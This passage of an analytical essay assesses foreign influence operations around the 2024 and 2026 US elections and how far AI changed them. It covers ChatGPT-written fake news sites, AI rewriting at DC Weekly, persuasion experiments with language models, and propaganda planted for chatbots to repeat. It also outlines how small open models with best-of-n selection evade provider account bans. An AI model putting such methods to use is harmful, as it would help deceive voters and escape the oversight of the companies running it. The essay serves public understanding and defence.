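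These statements can all be true. A government can prefer a candidate without running an operation for him, and Trump's opponent changed when Biden withdrew in July. But the 2023 article had presented the preference as background to a possible Chinese campaign in 2024, and no such campaign for Trump appeared. The closest was a network that Microsoft calls Storm-1852. Most of its accounts posed as conservatives voting for Trump, though a handful posted against him. Microsoft judged in *Russia leverages cyber proxies and Volga Flood assets in expansive influence efforts* (2024) that the operators wanted to spread doubt and confusion and did not care who won.

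China targeted candidates for lower offices, as ODNI had thought it might. Microsoft's *Lead-up to Election Day 2024* (2024) described attacks by Spamouflage, the network behind the Maui posts, on Republicans who had criticised Beijing. Its accounts used antisemitic language about Representative Barry Moore of Alabama and accused Senator Marco Rubio of corruption. They also attacked Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and then promoted her Democratic opponent. The campaign against Blackburn received "virtually no authentic engagement", although some real users responded to the posts about Moore.

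### What the companies found

Microsoft's August report also contained a finding about AI that Sanger and Gold left out of their article. An Iranian network, Storm-2035, was running four websites that posed as American news outlets. One, Nio Thinker, wrote for liberals and called Trump a "raving mad litigiosaur". Another, Savannah Time, claimed to be a conservative paper in Georgia. Microsoft concluded from the pages' source code and the articles' wording that the operators were probably using AI tools to rephrase stories stolen from real publications. This hid the stories' origin and helped the sites appear in search results.

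OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used Microsoft's information to look for the operators among its users. On August 16, it announced in *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) that it had closed their accounts. The operators had used ChatGPT to write articles for five websites and short comments for a dozen accounts on X and one on Instagram. Some of the X accounts posed as progressives and others as conservatives. They also posted about fashion and beauty, possibly to look more like real people.

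Most of the posts OpenAI found had few or no likes, shares or comments, and the company saw no sign that anyone had shared the articles on social media. It placed the operation at the low end of Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, which grades covert influence operations from 1 to 6. Category 2 means an operation is active on several platforms, but there is no evidence that real people are spreading its content widely.

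Closing the accounts did not stop the websites. In October Microsoft found that each was still publishing about eight articles a week, compared with about ten a week for one of them in August. The operators also returned to ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) describes a second round of bans.

Russian operators had far more success with videos, and the most widely seen used actors or ordinary editing. In one staged by a group called Storm-1516, a woman in a wheelchair said that Harris had paralysed her in a hit-and-run accident in San Francisco in 2011. The story appeared on the website of a nonexistent local television station, KBSF-TV. Swenson (2024) reported in *Microsoft traces fake Kamala Harris hit-and-run video back to Russian troll farm* that users spotted the fraud immediately. The X-rays came from online medical journals, and the video and the article spelled the woman's name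 differently. The video still drew millions of views.

Microsoft published figures for several of the Russian videos that autumn:

| Video | How the operators made it | Reported views |
|---|---|---|
| Harris hit-and-run accusation | Staged with an actor | Millions |
| Supposed Harris supporters attacking a person at a Trump rally | Staged | Millions |
| False claims about Harris on a New York billboard | Edited | Over 100,000 in four hours |
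| Harris saying Trump could not "even die with dignity" | AI-generated audio | Tens of thousands |
| Sexual assault accusation against Tim Walz | Manipulated, method disputed | Nearly 5 million in under 24 hours |

Microsoft concluded from this kind of evidence that simpler techniques "have much more impact and reach" than AI content. Clint Watts, the head of the Microsoft team, told Swenson that many foreign operators had tried AI, found it "probably more time-consuming and not more effective", and returned to simpler methods.

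The conclusion is reasonable, but it depends on a few videos that differed in many ways besides their use of AI. The Harris deepfake spread only after a correspondent for RT, the Russian state broadcaster, posted it, and a different subject or a first post from an account with more reach might have changed its view count. The Walz video was among the most viewed, but it is hard to classify because researchers disagreed about the kind and extent of manipulation it contained. Microsoft attributed it to Storm-1516 with only moderate confidence. All these figures count views, many of which may have come from people outside the United States or from people who did not believe what they saw.

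### Sanger's ranking of the dangers

On *The Daily*, Sanger called AI "a whole new factor" in the election, but his greatest worry was ransomware, software that locks an organisation's data until it pays a ransom. He feared an attack on voter registration rolls, largely because it would make people doubt the vote.

Intelligence analysts also took the threat of ransomware seriously. In ODNI's declassified memo *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024*, they considered it almost impossible for a foreign power to change vote counts without detection, but they could not rule out that criminals seeking a ransom would crash election systems by accident. Election offices are vulnerable even when they are not the direct target, according to *2024 Election Threat Landscape* (2024). Foreign hackers had also reached a county government in a swing state, where an Iranian group compromised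 a user account in May 2024. The account had minimal permissions, and Microsoft saw no sign that the hackers had gone further. If ransomware locked the voter rolls, it would cause long queues and confusion, but in most states a voter whose name is missing can cast a provisional ballot, which officials check later. The evidence therefore supports Sanger's ranking, because ransomware could have disrupted voting directly, while AI content had yet to find much of an audience.

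The host of *The Daily* suggested that such fears might be overblown. Sanger replied that overstating a threat may be necessary to get people to pay attention to it.

The best evidence for this reply comes from 2016. *How lessons learned from the 2016 campaign led US officials to be more open*, an Associated Press account carried by ABC News, describes how the Obama administration debated for weeks whether to accuse Russia, then issued a three-paragraph statement a month before the election. "We were completely caught off guard," Senator Mark Warner recalled. In 2024 officials blamed Iran just over a week after the Trump campaign disclosed the hack. But they got attention by being prompt and specific, and did not need to exaggerate.

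Exaggeration also does harm that Sanger's reply leaves out. Microsoft warned in its September report that "overinflating the threat" of Russian hacktivists could amplify groups whose attacks were mostly crude. Its own publicity was less restrained. Microsoft's *As the U.S. election nears, Russia, Iran and China step up influence* (2024) stated that deceptive foreign content "can significantly impact public perception and electoral outcomes", but said a few paragraphs later that most of the Russian videos it described had received minimal engagement.

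OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) reports that one of the network's operators asked ChatGPT for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the network proved Iranian cyber operations had more impact than Russia's or China's. OpenAI did not find the article online, but the request shows how an operation that reached almost nobody could try to use a warning as proof of success.

The reply is weakest when applied to Sanger's main fear, that an attack on the rolls would make voters lose confidence in the election. An exaggerated warning can cause some of that harm without any attack, which is partly why Obama's officials had hesitated in 2016. An accurate warning about ransomware would have been alarming enough, and it could have included instructions for voters whose names were missing.

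## How far AI had changed influence operations by the 2026 midterms

In 2023, Sanger and Myers reported RAND's prediction that AI would bring a "critical jump forward." This could mean that foreign operators would publish more, spend less, hide better, reach more people, or persuade more of the people they reached. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is strongest for an increase in the volume of material published. There is also good evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation, but much less that covert operators have used it to reach more voters.

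### Volume and cost

The best evidence on volume comes from DC Weekly, a Russian influence operation's website that posed as an American news outlet. The BBC and Clemson University exposed it in December 2023, after Clemson researchers had downloaded nearly everything on it. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues analysed the 22,889 articles it posted between April and November 2023. Until September 20, the operators copied stories word for word, mostly from RT and the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced the source's name with their own. Then they began using an OpenAI language model to rewrite stories, mostly from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the switch because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including a statement that the article favoured Republicans and Trump and showed Democrats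 in a negative light.

After the switch, daily output was 2.4 times as high as in the site's busier earlier months. Wack and colleagues chose that baseline because the operators had cut back sharply in the two months before September 20, and comparing with that lull would have exaggerated the increase. The researchers could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time.

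They also concluded that AI broadened the site's coverage, but one of their main measures does not quite show this. They estimated how evenly each article's text was spread across 28 topics, and the average score rose from 0.29 to 0.45. This measures how mixed individual articles were, but a site could publish mixed articles about the same few subjects every day. The change of sources is better evidence. Once a model could add the slant, the operators no longer depended on outlets that already shared it.

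Nobody outside the operation knows what DC Weekly cost to run, so the saving from AI is an inference from the site's output. Most of its articles were filler that made the site look real enough to host a dozen or so invented stories, largely about Ukrainian corruption, which the operators seem to have crafted individually. Tens of thousands of social media users, including members of Congress, repeated one about President Zelensky buying luxury yachts. AI made the filler cheaper to produce, but there is no sign that it was responsible for the stories people shared.

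### Persuasion

Wack and colleagues also tested whether the rewritten articles were less convincing. They showed 880 American adults ten articles about the war in Ukraine from each period and asked how much they agreed with the main point. Articles from both periods raised agreement. The older ones raised it slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible either way. A test with 20 articles could easily miss a small loss of persuasiveness. Still, the operators apparently more than doubled their output with little loss of quality. This fits RAND's view that AI would improve the messages themselves only incrementally.

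AI can be more persuasive in conversation than in a written message. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale, discussed the issue with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds, and then rated the statements again. A control group did not have the conversation. Talking with GPT-4o changed participants' views 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message by the same model, and with the newer GPT-4.5 the difference was 52 percent. A month after talking with GPT-4o, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained.

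The models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims. Models told to concentrate on facts and evidence shifted opinions by an average of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models simply told to be persuasive. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, but about 30 percent of the claims in such conversations were inaccurate, compared with 16 percent on average. The inaccuracy does not seem to be what changed people's minds, since one model told to fabricate information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A foreign intelligence service could therefore do well with mostly true material, as Russia did with the stolen emails of 2016.

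Tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.43 points. This result is relevant to GoLaxy, a Chinese company. In August 2025, Vanderbilt University researchers Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson described its internal documents in the Times, and said it had assembled profiles of at least 117 members of Congress and more than 2,000 other American public figures. GoLaxy denied building psychological profiles. Such files might help an operator decide whom to approach, but the British experiments suggest that using them to tailor an argument would make it only slightly more persuasive.

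Small models can also persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues had a small open model, of a kind that can run on a laptop, write at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and used a second model to pick the one most likely to change the person's mind. This raised its effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. An operator who does this doesn't depend on a ChatGPT account that OpenAI could close, so two of the obstacles ODNI listed in 2024, restrictions on commercial tools and a lack of sophisticated models, now matter less. Models have also improved since. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports in its title a result that Hackenburg and colleagues had only thought possible.

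### Reaching voters

The experiments' design removed ODNI's third obstacle, which was getting the content to the right people. Participants were paid volunteers who had to exchange at least two messages with the model, and they stayed nine minutes on average. A covert operator has to find voters, start a political conversation under a false identity, and hold their attention. Voters also hear from the other side before they vote. A ten-point shift is an average movement on an agreement scale, and it does not mean that one voter in ten changes sides.

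Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge most of this, and call the difficulty of getting people to sustain such conversations a "critical bottleneck". Adam Berinsky, a political scientist whose own experiments found that AI could shift attitudes more than traditional advertisements, made the same point. He said that anyone hoping to decide an election with AI still had to clear "the delivery problem", and that nobody had, according to MIT Political Science's *Adam Berinsky quoted in editorial by Thomas B. Edsall*.

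The New York Times' *A.I. Is Starting to Wear Down Democracy* gave a more alarming account, in which officials and experts said AI had begun to affect election results. Its examples included Romania, where the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of the 2024 presidential election. The court's ruling was about the campaign and does not show how many Romanians AI persuaded. Linzer and Harper (2025), in *Countdown to the Midterms*, found that generative AI had not caused the widespread catastrophes some people feared in 2024, but they warned against mistaking this for stability.

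Foreign operators have since tried other ways around the delivery problem. In October 2026, OpenAI described two operations that used ChatGPT to borrow other people's credibility. Drozdiak (2026), in *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation*, reported that Russians had used ChatGPT to help set up a fake think tank in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The think tank hired employees who did not know whom they were working for. According to The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), some of the operation's claims spread far enough to draw official denials. Iranian operators invented seven journalists, and about a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 articles under their names. The operators' AI-written social media comments drew little attention.

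This comes closer to RAND's forecast of a more plausible messenger than anything Sanger and Myers described in the Maui campaign. It is also an advance on Iran's fake news sites of 2024, which had to attract their own readers. But most of the Iranian material concerned the war with Iran, and only some dealt with American politics. Publication also doesn't mean the articles were widely read.

Operators can also plant material for chatbots to repeat. Drozdiak cites a July 2026 report by the British think tank Demos on findings from the research laboratory CASM Technology. Out of 3,000 queries, almost 500 drew answers in which chatbots treated a Russian propaganda group's falsehoods as legitimate. Many mainstream publishers block AI companies from collecting their articles, which leaves more room for propaganda. About half of American adults now use chatbots, and the method is promising for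 operators because readers have asked the question themselves and may trust the answer. But the CASM figure measures how often chatbots repeated the falsehoods, and nobody has shown how many voters asked about those subjects or believed what they read.

### Planning and concealment

Drozdiak's sources also worried that chatbots could be used to plan whole campaigns. Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the tools could help foreign operators identify audiences and become more effective. Bret Schafer of the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, expected AI agents to handle everything from reconnaissance to distribution. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has caught Russian and Iranian users building networks of fake profiles and news sites with it. In mid-October, though, it was not clear that anyone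 was using these planning methods against the midterms.

AI had a mixed record of concealing influence operations. In 2024 Barnes and Sanger wrote of "harder-to-trace technologies", and rewriting does hide where a stolen article came from. But DC Weekly's model also left notes that revealed its instructions, and companies that run chatbots can read what operators ask for, a source of evidence that was not available on Russian trolls in 2016. After DC Weekly was exposed, the people behind it soon had several similar sites running. All of this evidence comes from detected operations, so it cannot show how many better-hidden ones remain undetected.

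### The 2026 midterms

On September 18, 2026, the Times reported that, according to classified American assessments, the Kremlin had authorised another online influence campaign. NV's *US intelligence detects new campaign ahead of November midterms* (2026) summarised the article. In two waves over the preceding week, a network had posted apparently AI-generated videos on X and Bluesky that accused Democratic Senate candidates of corruption and antisemitism, among other things. Some imitated reports by CNN, the BBC and the Times. The targets included Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia and candidates in eight other states, including Maine and Alaska. Graphika attributed the videos to Operation Overload, also called Matryoshka, a Kremlin-linked operation known for impersonating news outlets.

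Officials told the Times that the campaign seemed less extensive and coordinated than some earlier ones, and they had found no Russian attempt to compromise voting equipment. AI had made fabricated video cheaper to produce, but lower production costs evidently do not determine how large a campaign a government chooses to run.

A month later Storm-1516, the Russian group that had staged the Harris hit-and-run story in 2024, spread two videos with a baseless accusation against a Democratic Senate candidate. According to NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), an account with few followers, created the previous month, posted the videos, and 15 accounts that Darren Linvill of Clemson identified as bots shared the post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings shared one of the videos, and other users then posted it in replies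 to politicians and journalists. Graphika thought the operators had probably made the videos with AI. Linvill said the group typically films real actors and uses AI to give them someone else's face.

One video had about 857,000 views within 24 hours, according to the research company Alethea. That is many more than the Harris deepfake drew in 2024 but far fewer than the false accusation against Tim Walz did, though a vice-presidential candidate attracts more interest than a Senate candidate. The three large accounts that shared the video probably drew more viewers to it than the face-swapping did. Researchers said that all three had spread the group's stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships. Russia increasingly pays influencers who already have an audience, so it still relies largely on people to spread its material.

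Linvill doubted that such videos change anyone's mind. "It is hard to persuade anybody of anything, ever," he told NPR, though he thought the videos could reinforce existing beliefs. Lisa Kaplan of Alethea thought the final posts aimed to provoke anger or fear to affect turnout. View counts don't measure either effect, or the effects of campaigns with broader aims, such as reducing support for Ukraine. China, according to one of Drozdiak's sources, concentrated on races relevant to its relations with the United States, while Iran tried to undermine faith in the electoral system.

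### Fewer official sources

In 2024 ODNI published regular election updates, which Sanger could compare with what companies told him. By 2026 the administration had cut much of the government's capacity to produce such warnings. The Brennan Center's *Trump Administration Cuts Make Elections More Vulnerable to Foreign Influence and Disinformation* (2026) describes the cuts. ODNI shed more than 500 people, about 30 percent of its staff, between January and August 2025, and then scaled back its Foreign Malign Influence Center. The FBI closed its task force on foreign influence, which the first Trump administration had created. The State Department closed its Global Engagement Center, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lost about a third of its workforce, reportedly including more than a dozen people who monitored foreign disinformation about elections.

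The administration argued that these programmes curtailed free speech. The argument has some merit where officials passed information about posts to social media companies, because Russia often amplifies things that Americans sincerely say. It is a much weaker reason for losing the analysts who study Russian operators, since their work doesn't remove anyone's posts. A White House spokeswoman told Drozdiak that the administration was protecting elections by prosecuting election crimes and strengthening infrastructure, but her reply addressed interference, not influence operations. Critics such as Schafer objected mainly to the timing: "As the capabilities have ramped up, we have ramped down." DiMolfetta (2026), in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier*, also reported weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry.

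The public record became thinner as a result. The intelligence agencies' annual threat assessment, published in March 2026, named no foreign threat to the elections, yet by September the Times was reporting classified assessments of a Russian campaign. These accounts may not conflict, since the classified work dated from "recent months". But readers could no longer check a newspaper's account against an official one, as they could in 2024, and had to rely more on anonymous officials, private researchers and opposition politicians. In October, Warner and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, briefed reporters on a classified report. Himes said nothing pointed to a capability or intention to interfere with voting, but he described "a pretty robust influence environment". However, both men reported better access under Jay Clayton, the new intelligence chief, according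 to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Russia targets Democrats and Ukraine supporters ahead of midterms*.

### The July address on China

The most prominent official statement about foreign meddling in 2026 concerned the 2020 election. In his *Address to the Nation on Election Security* (2026), delivered on July 16, President Trump announced the release of classified documents on China. He said that China had illicitly acquired 220 million American voter files, in "the largest compromise of election data in history", and that a "deep state" had hidden this from him. Deese's *How China stole voter registration from 220 million US citizens* (2026) also presented the acquisition as theft.

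The documents supported part of this. China did obtain the data, and its intelligence services apparently used voter records to match identities and analyse politics (SC Media, *Declassified documents detail China’s analysis of U.S. voter data*, 2026). But one released document described the registration data as publicly available on commercial websites (Jacobson and Sherman, *Fact-checking Trump's address on China, the 2020 election and what documents show*, 2026). China appeared to have downloaded it in 2022, too late to affect the 2020 election. None of the records indicated that China had altered voter rolls or ballots.

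The evidence on China's intentions is more substantial. According to a CIA note, China's policy in mid-2018 was to use domestic and foreign opponents of Trump to reduce his vote or prevent his re-election. The documents also show that American officials argued about how seriously to take this. Trump's claim of a cover-up is misleading because the agencies gave him a classified report on January 7, 2021, and published a declassified version two months later. The majority had high confidence that China had considered trying to change the result but had not tried. The published version included the dissent of one senior officer, who thought China had tried to undermine Trump's re-election, mainly through social media and official statements. Sanger and Myers's statement that China largely stayed out of the 2020 election therefore matches the majority view, though they could have mentioned that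 the agencies had disagreed.

Barnes and Haberman, two of Sanger's Times colleagues, pointed out in *Takeaways from Trump’s address to the nation* that Trump was calling for stronger protections after dismantling existing ones. They also noted former intelligence officials thought China had collected the data to design better influence campaigns, which is a reasonable worry. Trump instead spoke of elections "being rigged and stolen", although according to one of his own documents, vote-counting systems would be hard to manipulate on a large enough scale. Sanger had suggested on *The Daily* in 2024 that overstating a threat may be necessary to get attention. The address got plenty of attention, but Trump barely mentioned Russia, which by October was running the most aggressive online campaign around the midterms.
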